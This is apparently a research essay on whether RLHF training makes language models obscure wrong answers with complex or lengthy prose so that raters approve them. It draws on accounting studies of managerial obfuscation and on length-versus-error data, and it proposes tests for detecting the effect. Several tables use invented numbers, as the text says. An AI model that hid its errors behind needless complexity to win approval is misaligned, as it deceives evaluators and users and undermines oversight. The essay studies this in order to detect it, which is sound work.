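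Rating errors in training resemble the upward error on a secret number of 1. A rater should reject wrong answers and approve right ones, so confusion can only help the wrong answers and hurt the right ones. The net effect depends on how many answers are wrong.

Take again the raters who approve 30 percent of wrong answers in plain prose and 50 percent in complex prose, and so detect 70 and 50 percent of them. Suppose they also wrongly reject 10 percent of right answers in plain prose and 15 percent in complex prose. These figures are invented, but they show how the argument works. The table gives the overall percentage of answers that raters approve:

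| Share of answers that are wrong | All answers plain | All answers complex | Only wrong answers complex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 66 | 71 | 74 |
| 20% | 78 | 78 | 82 |
| 10% | 84 | 81.5 | 86 |

If 40 percent of answers are wrong, making every answer complex gains 8 points of approval on the wrong ones (40 percent of 20) and loses 3 on the right ones (60 percent of 5). Approval rises by 5 points. If only 10 percent are wrong, the gain is 2 points and the loss is 4.5, so approval falls by 2.5. In general, complexity across the board pays when

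share wrong × fall in detection > share right × rise in wrongful rejection

With these rates, the break-even point is an error rate of 20 percent. Training therefore favours complexity on all answers only if the model is wrong often enough, a condition missing from the conclusion of the four-step argument. It pushes a fairly reliable model towards plain prose, even though complexity would hide more of the model's mistakes.

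The last column of the table describes a model that internally distinguishes wrong answers from right ones well enough for training to make only the wrong ones complex. That earns the most approval at every error rate. Without that ability, training can only reward or discourage complexity in all answers. At an error rate of 40 percent, it would make right and wrong answers equally complex. The difference-in-differences would be zero, but this would still be strategic obfuscation. Strategic obfuscation therefore does not require complexity to rise only in wrong answers.

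Such a rise also doesn't show that a model can distinguish its wrong answers from its right ones. Suppose half the questions are hard, with 40 percent of answers wrong, and half are easy, with 10 percent wrong. If the model can recognise only how hard a question is, it gets the most approval by writing complex answers to hard questions and plain answers to easy ones. Then 80 percent of its wrong answers are complex, compared with 40 percent of its right ones, but there is no gap among answers to the same question. Habits that spread from hard questions would produce the same pattern.

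The approval model suggests a better test. Researchers can measure how often raters approve right and wrong answers in each style, calculate whether complexity raises or lowers overall approval, and see whether training moves in the same direction. If answers become more complex even though complexity lowers approval, something else is responsible. Changing the checker gives a similar prediction. Suppose extra time raises the share of errors raters catch in complex prose from 50 to 65 percent and changes nothing else. At an error rate of 40 percent, complexity now gains 2 points of approval and loses 3, which reverses the incentive.

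In the same example, complexity should matter mainly on tasks that are too hard for the model to learn to answer correctly. Correcting a wrong answer in plain prose raises its chance of approval from 30 to 90 percent, while making the wrong answer complex raises it only to 50, so a model that can learn to be correct gains much more by doing so. Once answers are complex, though, the incentive to correct mistakes shrinks from 60 points to 35, because a correction raises the chance of approval only from 50 to 85 percent. Wen and colleagues' experiment bears on whether anything like this happens in trained models.

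### Why good answers may be complex too

The approval model takes the raters' habits as given. Asriyan, Foarta and Vanasco (2023), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Complex*, instead model a buyer who reasons correctly about what she can learn. A designer makes a good or bad product and chooses whether to make it simpler or more complex. The buyer examines it and receives a signal of its quality, which is wrong more often when the product is complex. She can see how complex the product is, but not whether the designer made it so on purpose. She buys if the product seems likely enough to be good.

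If simplifying a product guaranteed a perfect signal of its quality, designers would make only good products and keep them all simple. This changes when even a simple product can mislead the buyer. Suppose she believes that 80 percent of products are good and buys whenever the chance that a product is good is at least 50 percent. If the signal from a simple product is wrong 10 percent of the time, a bad signal lowers that chance to 31 percent, and she doesn't buy. If the signal from a complex product is wrong 30 percent of the time, a bad signal lowers it only to 63 percent, so she buys anyway. Complexity therefore raises a good product's chance of selling from 90 percent to 100, because the buyer no longer rejects it when the signal is wrong. The designer of a bad product gains far more, since its chance of selling rises from 10 percent to 100.

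The incentive reverses when the buyer believes that only 20 percent of products are good. She buys after a good signal if it is wrong 10 percent of the time, but not if it is wrong 30 percent of the time. She therefore always refuses a complex product, so even the designer of a bad product prefers simplicity, which leaves a chance that she will mistake the product for a good one. Asriyan and colleagues find that designers simplify everything when buyers are very distrustful and complicate everything when buyers are very trusting. In a range between these extremes, designers complicate only bad products.

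This can be reconciled with the approval model, in which complexity increases approval when many answers are wrong, by separating how often answers are wrong from how often raters expect them to be. A rater who can't follow an answer falls back on her expectations, so complexity should increase approval most when a model is less reliable than its raters believe. In the economic model, buyers' beliefs have to match the true share of good products, whereas raters who never learn the right answers can remain too trusting.

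How evaluators treat answers they cannot follow may therefore matter as much as how well they find errors. Developers could instruct raters to reject any answer they cannot verify. If raters had been approving complex answers by default, this rule should make answers plainer even if raters get no better at finding errors. However, raters would also reject correct answers that really are difficult.

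Company reports suggest another reason that complexity can accompany good news. Aghamolla and Smith (2022), in *Strategic complexity in disclosure*, compared the complexity of quarterly reports from 1994 to 2019 with investors' reactions to each company's earnings announcement. Companies with very good news and companies with very bad news both wrote more complex reports than those in between, although the averages differed by only about 0.15 points on the Fog index. Aghamolla and Smith attribute this pattern to two kinds of complexity, which a Fog score cannot distinguish. In their explanation, managers with bad news add irrelevant detail or needless jargon, while managers with very good news include technical detail that expert investors can use.

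## The view that complex answers carry complex information

The third explanation is that some things are hard to say simply. Whether a married couple should file their taxes jointly may depend on their incomes, deductions and student loans. An answer that leaves these out is easier to read but less useful. Some complexity is therefore needed to convey the content, while some may be unnecessary. A raw complexity score combines the two, although the first helps readers judge the answer and the second hinders them. Aghamolla and Smith faced this problem with company reports.

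Accounting researchers have argued since 2008 about whether complex writing reflects complex information. That year, Li found that companies with poor earnings wrote annual reports with higher Fog scores, which suggested that managers were hiding bad results behind difficult prose. Bloomfield replied the same year that bad news may simply be harder to describe. Efretuei and Hussainey (2022), in *The Fog Index in Accounting Research*, reviewed 126 articles and concluded that the main challenge in using the index is still to separate obfuscation from the complexity of a company's circumstances.

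Prose can also be complex because it is poorly written, in which case the complexity neither informs the reader nor serves to hide anything. Asay, who had studied how readability affects investors, suggested in a press release from the American Accounting Association (2017) that deliberate obfuscation probably matters less than the difficulty of writing readably, which takes more effort when results are disappointing.

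### Separating the two parts in earnings calls

Bushee, Gow and Taylor (2018), in *Linguistic Complexity in Firm Disclosures*, tried to estimate how complex a manager's language needed to be. They used quarterly earnings calls, in which managers present a company's results and then answer questions from analysts, who advise investors. Calls contain less standard legal wording than written filings, as *Financial statement comparability and managers linguistic choices in conference calls* (2023) explains, so their language varies more from one quarter to the next. Calls also record both managers and analysts discussing the same business. Analysts want to obtain useful information and pass it on, so they have little reason to obfuscate, and complex questions from them probably mean that the business is complex.

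The method has three steps. The first is to calculate separate Fog scores, based on sentence length and the share of long words, for the managers' presentation, the managers' answers and the analysts' questions. The second is to fit a regression, a formula that predicts the managers' score from the analysts' score and from measures of how complicated the business is:

managers' Fog = constant + b × analysts' Fog + effects of business complexity + residual

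The business measures include the company's size, debt, acquisitions, research spending and restructuring charges. The third step splits each manager's score in two. The score the regression predicts is the information component, and the residual (the actual score minus the prediction) is the obfuscation component.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the managers of a laundromat chain and a drug developer both score 15. The regression predicts 12 for the laundromat chain and 16 for the drug developer, so the obfuscation component is +3 for the laundromat managers and −1 for the drug developer's managers.

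The residual labeled obfuscation might reflect something else, so Bushee and colleagues tested whether the two components had different effects on investors. They looked at information asymmetry, which exists when some investors know more than others. Investors who fear that the other side of a trade knows more are less willing to trade, so each dollar of trading tends to move the share price further. Bushee and colleagues estimated the asymmetry from this price movement, a standard measure of illiquidity. The sample contained 60,172 calls from 2002 to 2011, according to Arnold's (2018) summary of *Linguistic Complexity in Firm Disclosures* for finance professionals.

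A higher raw Fog score was associated with more information asymmetry in presentations but less in answers. In both parts of the call, however, a higher information component was associated with less asymmetry and a higher obfuscation component with more. Arnold reports that the obfuscation component lowered liquidity by as much as 12 percent at median values. He notes that the complex language of poorly performing companies was generally part obfuscation and part information, so Li and Bloomfield may both have been right.

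Bushee and colleagues argue that errors in the split would have made this pattern harder to find. If some obfuscation had ended up in the information component, the two components would have looked more alike. Instead, they had opposite relations to asymmetry. The results also held when the researchers compared calls by the same company or the same manager, and when they controlled for jargon, tone and the number of words.

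### Predicting future earnings

If managers obfuscate when they expect trouble, the residual, or obfuscation component, should predict worse results. Bushee and Huang (2024), in *Do Analysts and Investors Efficiently Respond to Managerial Linguistic Complexity*, found that higher obfuscation components preceded lower earnings growth and higher information components preceded higher growth. This evidence is useful because next year's earnings do not depend on how investors reacted to the call.

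The effects were small, however. In the working paper, which used calls from 2006 to 2016, Bushee and Huang measured growth as the change in operating income over the next year, as a percentage of the company's assets. When the obfuscation component of a presentation was one standard deviation higher, growth was about 0.12 percentage points lower, while the standard deviation of growth was 5.8 points. The information component was strongly related to growth among companies whose accounting estimates had raised their reported profits, but the relation was not statistically significant among the rest.

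In the working paper, analysts' language and the business measures explained 20.5 percent of the variation in the Fog of managers' answers across 71,648 calls, but only 7.3 percent of the variation in presentations. The method counts the rest as obfuscation, including variation due to personal speaking style, clumsy sentences and the crudeness of the Fog index. A high residual is therefore weak evidence that a particular manager is obfuscating, even if residuals predict earnings on average.

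Residuals also average zero by construction. If every manager added two points of needless complexity, the regression would include those points in its constant, and the method would count them as information. The method can identify managers who are harder to follow than their peers in similar circumstances, but it cannot show whether managers as a group obfuscate.

The analysts are also not fully independent of the managers. Bushee and Huang assume that managers who want to inform will engage with analysts and encourage more complex questions. But analysts might also pick up a manager's needless jargon, in which case the regression would misclassify that jargon as information.

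Analysts seemed to tell the two components apart, lowering their earnings forecasts after calls with a high obfuscation component and raising them after calls with a high information component. Share prices reacted to obfuscation immediately but to the information component only later, when analysts published their reports. Bushee and Huang found that this delay disappeared on calls in which investors asked questions themselves. Raters who can only read a model's answer are more like the investors who only listened, so they may not give credit for complexity that an expert would find useful.

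### Whether numbers explain the readability results

*The Primacy of Numbers in Financial and Accounting Disclosures* (Siano and Wysocki, 2019) raised a different objection to research based on readability scores. Such research usually ignores the numbers in a text, but numbers tend to appear alongside plain words, as in "Sales fell 12 percent to $40 million." A high Fog score might therefore reflect a shortage of numbers.

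In 1,095 *Wall Street Journal* articles from 1992 on subjects such as trade and monetary policy, sentences without numbers scored almost 4 Fog points higher than sentences with numbers, a difference of about 25 percent. Journalists writing about monetary policy have no company results to hide, so the pattern can arise without obfuscation.

Siano and Wysocki then examined the section of annual reports in which managers discuss the company's results. In 77,144 reports from 1994 to 2017, the correlation between the Fog score and the ratio of numbers to words was −0.446. When they repeated Li's analysis with this ratio included, the link between low profits and high Fog became much weaker and sometimes lost statistical significance. In quarterly reports from 1987 to 1993, the link was no longer significant. The ratio also accounted for an earlier finding that companies with less readable reports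 attract more analysts.

This is a serious problem for treating raw Fog as a sign of obfuscation, but it does not rule out obfuscation by managers. Siano and Wysocki also found that less profitable companies included fewer numbers, even after controlling for Fog. Managers with poor results might leave out the figures and write in abstractions instead. Controlling for numbers would then remove some of the obfuscation that researchers were trying to measure. Siano and Wysocki do not settle whether numbers make prose plainer or managers' aims determine both.

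The objection applies less directly to Bushee and colleagues, because Siano and Wysocki tested raw scores in written documents, not the two components in calls. It could still matter for calls. Campbell, Zheng and Zhou (2021), in *Number of Numbers*, hypothesise that investors face less risk from missing information when managers give a larger share of their information in numbers. If so, managers who avoid figures could both score higher on Fog and leave investors less informed, for reasons that have little to do with the length of their words.

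Financial reports still need words around their numbers, though. Ahn, Hoitash and Hoitash (2022), in *Are Words Beneficial to the Consumption of Numbers in Financial Reports?*, recommend that companies include enough narrative to explain their figures, because doing so makes reports more useful to analysts and investors. This at least partly answers Siano and Wysocki, who give the text a secondary role.

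More recent support for the information view comes from *Information Flow and Market Efficiency* (Barth, Mansouri and Wöbbeking, 2025), which measures complexity by financial jargon rather than sentence length or syllables. It counts the jargon in managers' answers on 137,144 earnings calls, using a glossary of more than 8,500 entries. More jargon went with more trading and a smaller gap between buying and selling prices after the call, which suggests that investors were better informed. To test whether jargon caused these effects, the study uses the Plain Writing Act of 2010, a US law promoting plain language in written documents. Managers used less jargon on calls after the law, and the fall in jargon went with less efficient markets. The causal conclusion depends on the law having affected markets only through jargon, which is hard to verify. The study also concerns specialists talking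 to one another, and the same jargon could easily confuse a customer deciding whether to buy the shares.

### A benchmark for model answers

Researchers could adapt the method of Bushee and colleagues to language models by analyzing a model's answer instead of a manager's language. The benchmark would be answers to the same question from writers with no stake in approval, such as experts paid a fixed fee. These writers should address the same reader as the model, because an explanation for a tax accountant can be more technical than one for a shopper. The complexity of their answers estimates how much complexity the question requires. Any additional complexity in the model's answer may be obfuscation.

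The following invented Fog scores compare a model's answers before and after RLHF on the shirt problem and on a question about filing taxes jointly.

| | Shirt price | Joint tax filing |
|---|---|---|
| Independent writers | 4 | 13 |
| Model before RLHF | 5 | 14 |
| Model after RLHF | 9 | 14.5 |
| Excess before RLHF | 1 | 1 |
| Excess after RLHF | 5 | 1.5 |

After RLHF, the tax answer has the higher raw score, but nearly all of its complexity also appears in the independent writers' answers. The shirt answer is easier to read but has 5 points of excess complexity, 4 of which appeared during training, so a search for obfuscation should start there.

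Subtracting the benchmark directly also preserves the average excess complexity, which is 3.25 points after RLHF in this example. If researchers instead fitted a regression to the trained model's answers, the constant would absorb this average and the residuals would average zero. They would then count complexity the model adds to every answer as information.

The next step is to test whether the excess complexity hides errors. Bushee and colleagues used information asymmetry as their measure, and the natural substitute here is the rate at which evaluators detect errors. But simply correlating this rate with the two components would be misleading, because difficult questions require complex answers and also make mistakes harder to find. The information component would therefore appear to hide errors even if it helped evaluators.

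A better test changes the answer while keeping the question and the mistake the same. Suppose evaluators catch 50 percent of the mistakes in a set of full answers. Editors who do not know where the mistakes are then make two versions of each answer. In one, they remove only the excess complexity, and evaluators catch 65 percent. In the other, they keep the excess but remove details that the independent writers also included, and evaluators catch 40 percent. These invented results would show that the excess makes evaluators miss mistakes and that the necessary detail helps them catch mistakes. Researchers would still have to show that training added the excess because evaluators missed the mistakes.

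The information view makes different predictions from its rivals. It allows wrong answers to be more complex than right ones overall, because hard questions produce both complexity and mistakes. But it gives no reason for training to widen the gap in complexity between wrong and right answers to the same question. It also predicts that complexity depends on the question and the reader. If a developer replaces hurried raters with experts, answers might become more technical because experts can use the detail, whereas the obfuscation view would usually predict plainer answers. The information view doesn't require the model to represent its own answer as wrong.

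### Where the comparison breaks down

The benchmark is reliable only if its writers answer the questions well. If the person answering the tax question forgets about student loans and writes an answer with a Fog score of 9, the model's excess rises from 1.5 to 5.5 points, and a thorough answer looks like obfuscation. This problem gets worse as models improve, because fewer people can write a competent benchmark for the hardest questions, where evaluators most need help.

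Using another model as the writer would be cheaper but also has problems. The same model before RLHF may be unable to answer the question, and it learned to write from text by people who often wanted approval themselves. A model trained only for correctness isn't rewarded for pleasing raters, but Kirchner and colleagues found that such training can itself make solutions harder to check.

Two good answers may also have different complexity scores because they use different methods. One programmer might solve a problem with a short recursive function, which calls itself, and another with a long loop, without either hiding anything. Researchers could collect several benchmark answers and compare the model's answer with the one whose method is most similar. However, training might favour methods that evaluators find hard to check, and matching answers by method would then hide that effect. Controlling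 for numbers in company reports creates the same difficulty. The excess is therefore worth reporting both with and without such adjustments.

Some of the excess is also incidental verbosity, and how much depends on the measure. A word count would detect the padding in the long, plain answer about the shirt, which a Fog benchmark would miss, but it would not detect the dense version. Researchers would need to measure both length and readability, then test separately whether removing the padding or simplifying the prose helps evaluators find mistakes.

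Finally, an answer can mislead without exceeding any complexity benchmark. *Formal and Informal Language in Earnings Conference Calls* reports that informal language on calls was associated with lower subsequent earnings, and concludes that managers used it to obscure bad news. A chatty answer that omits the one figure a reader could check might be shorter than the independent writers' answers and have a lower Fog score. A low residual therefore does not show that an answer is easy to check.

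## Do wrong answers become longer and harder to read?

If training teaches a model to hide its mistakes behind extra words, its wrong answers should lengthen more than its right ones. Testing this requires measuring answer length before and after training, but most researchers measure a model only once. They usually find that its wrong answers are longer than its right ones, which could have many causes.

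Most of the data also concern reasoning traces, the steps that some models write out before a final answer. During training, a program often checks only the final result, so nobody has to follow the trace. Answers written for people would be a better test, but there is less evidence about them.

### Reasoning traces and worked solutions

Fatemi and colleagues compared the lengths of right and wrong answers from four models. Two of them, the R1-Distill models, write long reasoning traces because they learned from the output of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. The other two, Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct and Phi-4, write ordinary worked solutions, which are closer to what a user reads. The tests were MATH500 (500 competition problems), AIME 2024 (30 harder ones) and MMLU-STEM (3,018 multiple-choice questions on science and engineering). The table gives the average number of tokens in right answers, then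 in wrong ones:

| Model | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | MMLU-STEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill, 1.5 billion parameters | 3,518 / 11,519 | 7,462 / 14,269 | 1,577 / 3,431 |
| R1-Distill, 7 billion | 3,204 / 10,436 | 6,953 / 14,576 | 818 / 1,377 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct, 1.5 billion | 477 / 815 | 779 / 989 | 382 / 460 |
| Phi-4 | 529 / 1,107 | 932 / 1,333 | 383 / 406 |

Wrong answers are longer than right ones in all twelve comparisons, but by very different amounts. On MATH500, the reasoning models' wrong answers are more than three times as long as their right ones, while on MMLU-STEM, Phi-4's wrong answers are only 6 percent longer.

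Some wrong answers are long because the model reached its token limit before giving a result. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, checked whether these cutoffs explained the link between length and error. Across six mathematics benchmarks, longer answers were more likely to be wrong, especially above 10,000 tokens. Nearly all answers close to the 32,000-token limit were wrong, but the trend also held among answers that finished well short of it.

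Hochlehnert and colleagues found a stronger trend in models trained with reinforcement learning than in models trained to imitate worked examples. This difference may not mean that reinforcement learning lengthens wrong answers in particular, because the two groups mostly started from different models. The trend was also clear in R1-Distill, which learned by imitation, before other developers trained it further with reinforcement learning.

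The same pattern appears in medicine, where *Medical Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that DeepSeek R1's reasoning averaged 8,118 characters when its answer was wrong and 3,648 when it was right. The paper suggests that long explanations may signal uncertainty or attempts to rationalize a wrong conclusion. Rationalizing would resemble obfuscation, but a difference in length can't distinguish it from uncertainty. The reported test statistics (t = −2.74, p = 0.032) imply only about six degrees of freedom, so the average for wrong answers probably comes from a handful of cases.

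Wrong answers are not always longer. On the difficult Korean questions in *KAIO* (2025), most models showed no detectable difference in length between right and wrong answers, and two wrote more when they were right. GPT-5 averaged 8,807 tokens for right answers and 5,532 for wrong ones, and Qwen3-32B averaged 10,931 and 6,570. A model might fail a hard question because it stops too early, which would make its wrong answers shorter.

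### Answers written for people

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether longer responses were less accurate, using questions that needed no more than three tokens to answer. They scored the responses of 14 models by recall, the share of the correct answer's words that each response contained. On Qasper, a set of questions about research papers, concise responses averaged 62.8 percent and verbose ones 42.4. On the other four datasets, verbose responses scored between 8.7 and 12.7 points lower on average. Longer responses have more chances to match the correct answer, so recall probably understates the difference. Still, some models did better when verbose. On one dataset, Claude 3 Haiku scored 58.0 percent when verbose and 48.9 when concise.

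Zhang and colleagues call the habit "verbosity compensation" and compare it to the way people hesitate when unsure. To test the comparison, they measured the models' uncertainty. For models whose internal probabilities they could see, they used perplexity, which is high when a model gave low probability to the words it wrote. For the one closed model in this test, they used a score based on how much several answers to the same question differed. Uncertainty rose with answer length in all four models, with a sharp increase at around three tokens.

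They also suggest how uncertainty could produce the extra words. A confident model puts most of its probability on an informative first word, such as the number the user asked for, while an unsure model spreads its probability over many words, so a safe opening, such as repeating the question, can become the most likely. Such an opening is rarely a complete answer, so the model has to keep writing.

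On this account, wrong answers can be wordier even if no evaluator missed a mistake. But Zhang and colleagues did not compare the models before and after RLHF, so ratings could have strengthened the tendency, for example by rewarding lists of candidate answers that are hard to mark wrong.

Models also hedge with words such as "probably", which could make wrong answers slightly longer. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that models hedged in 24.7 percent of wrong answers and 11.1 percent of right ones. Hedging was still a poor guide to errors. Given one wrong and one right answer chosen at random, it would identify the wrong one about 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. About three quarters of the wrong answers contained no hedge, so hedging could account for only part of any difference in length.

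The relationship can reverse in longer answers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that, across 11,055 free-text answers from 15 models, longer answers tended to score as more correct. Two language models scored the answers by comparing each with one written by an expert. Full legal analyses averaged 308 words and a score of 0.475, while answers to narrower questions averaged 91 words and 0.364. The paper attributes this difference partly to length, because a longer answer gives the scoring models more correct content to credit. A measure of correctness can therefore be biased toward longer answers, which would hide any tendency for wrong answers to be longer.

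Evidence on readability is scarcer. *RephQA* (2025), a study of answers to public health questions for patients, found that training models with a reward for readable text made their answers much easier to read but often less accurate. This suggests that a model's wrong answers need not be its hardest to read. The main evidence that training makes wrong answers more complex, rather than just longer, comes from the programs in Wen and colleagues' RLHF experiment.

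### Hard questions produce long answers and errors

Suppose a model answers 100 easy questions and 100 hard ones. It writes 100 tokens for every easy question and gets 10 wrong, and it writes 300 tokens for every hard question and gets 60 wrong. Its right answers then average 162 tokens and its wrong ones 271, even though right and wrong answers to the same kind of question are equally long. The gap arises because hard questions get longer answers and account for most of the wrong ones.

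The results of Fatemi and colleagues show this confound. Phi-4's right answers on AIME averaged 932 tokens, more than twice the 406 its wrong answers averaged on MMLU-STEM, so answer length depended more on the test than on whether the answer was right.

Su, Healey and colleagues (2025), in *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, separated difficulty from error by looking only at right answers. They had two 1.5-billion-parameter models, R1-Distill and DeepScaleR, answer each question in two mathematics datasets ten times. They called a question easy for a model if it answered correctly all ten times. On MATH, a set of competition problems, DeepScaleR averaged 1,691 tokens on questions that were easy for both models and 2,833 on questions that were easy only for DeepScaleR. It made no mistakes on either group, so errors cannot explain why its answers to the second group were 68 percent longer.

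Length does not keep rising with difficulty, however. R1-Distill averaged 7,387 tokens on MATH questions that it got wrong all ten times but DeepScaleR sometimes solved, and 6,500 on those that DeepScaleR also always got wrong. Su and colleagues suggest that models may fail to recognise how hard some questions are, or lack the knowledge to continue. A statistical adjustment that assumes each step in difficulty adds a fixed number of tokens would therefore be unreliable.

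Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, asked nine models to predict the output of 50 short programs. They then made the task harder by disguising the programs without changing their behavior, for example by giving variables meaningless or misleading names or by scrambling the order in which the code appeared to run. The obfuscation in this experiment is in the programs the models read, not in the models' answers.

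The average length of the reasoning traces, in tokens, was:

| Version of the program | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 910.7 | 978.1 |
| Meaningless names | 924.9 | 1,011.4 |
| Misleading names | 962.1 | 1,014.4 |
| Scrambled structure | 976.3 | 1,024.3 |
| Renamed and scrambled | 938.1 | 1,028.3 |

Le and colleagues found that wrong traces were 48 to 90 tokens longer than right ones in every version, but the difference was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.33) when they accounted for which program and which model each trace came from. Programs that produced longer traces also had lower accuracy (correlation −0.52). They conclude that trace length reflects the difficulty of the task. The raw gap is therefore weak evidence that wrong traces are longer than right ones on the same program, though the test could have missed a small difference.

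The last row shows another problem with comparing averages. Traces that ended in right answers got longer as the programs were more heavily disguised, but were shorter for programs that were both renamed and scrambled. Le and colleagues say this is likely because the models could solve only the simplest of these programs, which need less reasoning. A change in which questions a model gets right can therefore change the average length of its right answers, even if it writes as much as before on each question.

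### Several answers to the same question

A model usually answers the same question differently each time, and some of its answers may be right while others are wrong. Comparing these answers holds the difficulty of the question fixed. Su and colleagues sorted the ten answers to each question from shortest to longest and calculated how often the answers at each position were right.

Of its ten answers to each question, R1-Distill was most accurate in the second-shortest on MATH and the fourth-shortest on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. DeepScaleR was most accurate in its shortest answers on MATH and its second-shortest on GSM8K. Accuracy tended to fall as answers grew longer than these. In every combination of model and dataset, the shortest answer was right for more than 60 percent of questions.

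The same question can thus produce longer wrong answers, but the experiment may exaggerate the effect because the models could write only about 8,000 tokens. Wrong answers on MATH averaged more than 6,000 tokens, so many of them were probably close to the limit. An answer that reached the limit before giving a result would be long, and wrong because it was cut off. Hochlehnert and colleagues dealt with this problem but pooled answers to different questions, while Su and colleagues compared answers to the same question but did not account for the limit. A convincing test needs to control for both the question and the token limit.

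Even when wrong answers are longer than correct answers to the same question, the difference could arise without an evaluator. Su and colleagues suggest that continuing after reaching a correct result gives a model more chances to introduce mistakes. Fatemi and colleagues describe dead ends, points from which a model is unlikely to reach the right answer and may repeat itself endlessly or go off on a detour. In the first case, extra length causes the error, and in the second, an early error causes the extra length.

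### Whether training widens the gap

The difference-in-differences removes whatever gap existed before training. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *R²PO*, provide the numbers needed to calculate it for two kinds of training on GSM8K. One is GRPO, and the other is R²PO, their modified version, which adds a temporary component to make the answers written during training more varied. They measured average length in tokens on the first 100 test questions:

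| | Reference model | After GRPO | After R²PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 211.61 | 211.95 | 204.12 |
| Wrong answers | 281.22 | 295.28 | 281.59 |
| Gap | 69.61 | 83.33 | 77.47 |
| Change in gap | | +13.72 | +7.86 |

Under GRPO, right answers hardly changed in length while wrong ones grew by 14 tokens, so the gap between them widened by 13.72. The obfuscation view predicts this pattern, but there was no human rater to mislead, because a program checked whether the final number was correct and the format was right. Wang and colleagues attribute the growth to GRPO's lighter penalty per token on long wrong answers.

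Although Wang and colleagues label the reference model "Base", it had already gone through 100 steps of GRPO. They chose it because its answers were by then in a standard enough format to compare fairly. The calculation therefore leaves out any change in the first 100 steps, when the model was learning the format.

The sample is also very small. Their GRPO-trained models solved 81 and 89 percent of the full GSM8K test. At those rates, with one answer per question, the average length of wrong answers would be based on only 11 to 19 answers. If there were 19, a single answer that grew by about 270 tokens would account for the whole increase. The result illustrates the method but is too weak to establish that the gap widened.

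In the R²PO column, the gap widened by 7.86 tokens, mostly because right answers became 7.49 tokens shorter. Wrong answers grew by only 0.37 tokens. A model that learns to be more concise when it is right would look suspicious if judged only by the change in the gap. Researchers should report all four averages as well as the final difference.

Training can also widen the gap without changing the length of any answer, by changing which questions the model gets wrong. In the earlier example of 100 easy and 100 hard questions, suppose training eliminates the model's mistakes on the easy ones and reduces those on the hard ones from 60 to 50. The model still writes 100 tokens for every easy question and 300 for every hard one. Right answers now average 167 tokens and wrong ones 300, so the gap has widened from 110 to 133 tokens. This difference-in-differences of 23 tokens is larger than the one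 in the GRPO example.

Larger samples do not solve these problems. DeepScaleR is R1-Distill after further reinforcement learning, so the averages that Su and colleagues report for the two models allow another before-and-after comparison:

| | GSM8K, before | GSM8K, after | MATH, before | MATH, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 667 | 1,375 | 2,907 | 2,460 |
| Wrong answers | 842 | 3,069 | 6,521 | 6,106 |
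| Gap | 176 | 1,694 | 3,614 | 3,646 |

The gap widened by 1,519 tokens on GSM8K but by only 32 on MATH, so the training appears to have had an enormous effect on wrong answers or almost none, depending on the benchmark. The token limit may explain part of the difference, because wrong answers on MATH had much less room to grow. The mix of questions that each model got wrong also differed.

Comparing changes in tokens can also mislead. If right answers average 100 tokens and wrong ones 150, lengthening every answer by 20 percent widens the gap from 50 tokens to 60, although the training treated both kinds alike. Comparing percentage changes avoids this. In the data from Wang and colleagues, wrong answers still grew more than right ones under GRPO by this measure, by 5 percent against 0.2 percent. On MATH, DeepScaleR's right answers were 15 percent shorter than R1-Distill's and its wrong ones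 6 percent shorter, a larger difference than it appears from the 32 tokens.

### Measuring the change on the same questions

A better version of the difference-in-differences starts from individual questions. Researchers would collect many answers to each question before and after training and calculate

gap for a question = average length of its wrong answers − average length of its right answers

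Researchers would then subtract each question's gap before training from its gap after training and average the results. Because this compares each question with itself, the average would not rise just because the questions the model still gets wrong after training are harder. The same calculation works for readability scores, or for the complexity that remains after subtracting what independent writers needed.

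This calculation can only use questions that have both right and wrong answers before training and after it. That excludes questions the model always fails, where the obfuscation view predicts some of the strongest effects. For these questions, researchers could compare the model's wrong answers from before and after training with the independent writers' answers. This test is weaker because, without right answers from the model, researchers can't measure how much training lengthened its writing in general.

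The right and wrong answers also have to come from the same method, because a method that makes answers both longer and less accurate would create a length gap by itself. *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability* (2026), a study of radiology questions, compares their lengths separately for each method. Prompts and token limits need to stay the same for similar reasons, and researchers should check whether the result holds without the answers that reached the token limit.

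With these controls, a widening gap would show that training had affected right and wrong answers to the same questions differently. It would count against two other explanations, that training rewarded length uniformly and that the extra words only reflect the complexity of the question. But GRPO's division by length could also widen the gap, as could a growing tendency to keep writing after a mistake. A constant gap would not rule out strategic obfuscation, because training can make right and wrong answers equally complex when raters miss enough of the errors.

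To find out how much the raters contribute, researchers could train two copies of the same model with the same loss function, one on hurried human ratings and the other on an automatic check of the final result. Suppose the length gap between wrong and right answers grew by 14 tokens with the automatic check and by 40 with the ratings. Errors that raters overlooked could then explain at most the other 26 tokens, and researchers would have to run an experiment with the raters to establish whether the extra length made them miss mistakes.

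## The study of evaluators misled after RLHF, and the dispute over it

The main experiment with human evaluators is by Wen and colleagues (ICLR 2025), who asked people to judge a model's answers from before and after RLHF. People approved more of the answers after training, although hardly more of them were correct, and wrong programs had become harder to read. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reported serious flaws in how the models were trained. These flaws weaken the reading comprehension result more than the programming result, which is the only one that concerns complexity.

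### How the experiment worked

The first task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens. For each question, Wen and colleagues kept two of the four answer options, the correct one and the wrong one with the most human votes. The model had to choose an option and argue for it. The second task used APPS, a set of programming problems with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem.

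Llama 2 answered the questions and DeepSeek-Coder wrote the programs, both in versions with 7 billion parameters. The researchers first trained each model to imitate example answers, then used PPO to raise its reward. On QuALITY they tried two reward models. The task-specific one learned from people's judgments of similar answers and arguments, and the general one learned from Chatbot Arena, a website whose users compare replies from two models.

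Wen and colleagues had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they built a substitute. In a pilot study, evaluators often judged programs by running simple tests, about 2.4 per program. The researchers therefore gave a program a reward of 1 if it passed the two simplest of the puzzle's own tests and 0 otherwise. This reward matched human judgments (correlation 0.59) almost as well as one person's judgments matched another's (0.63), and better than true correctness did (0.49).

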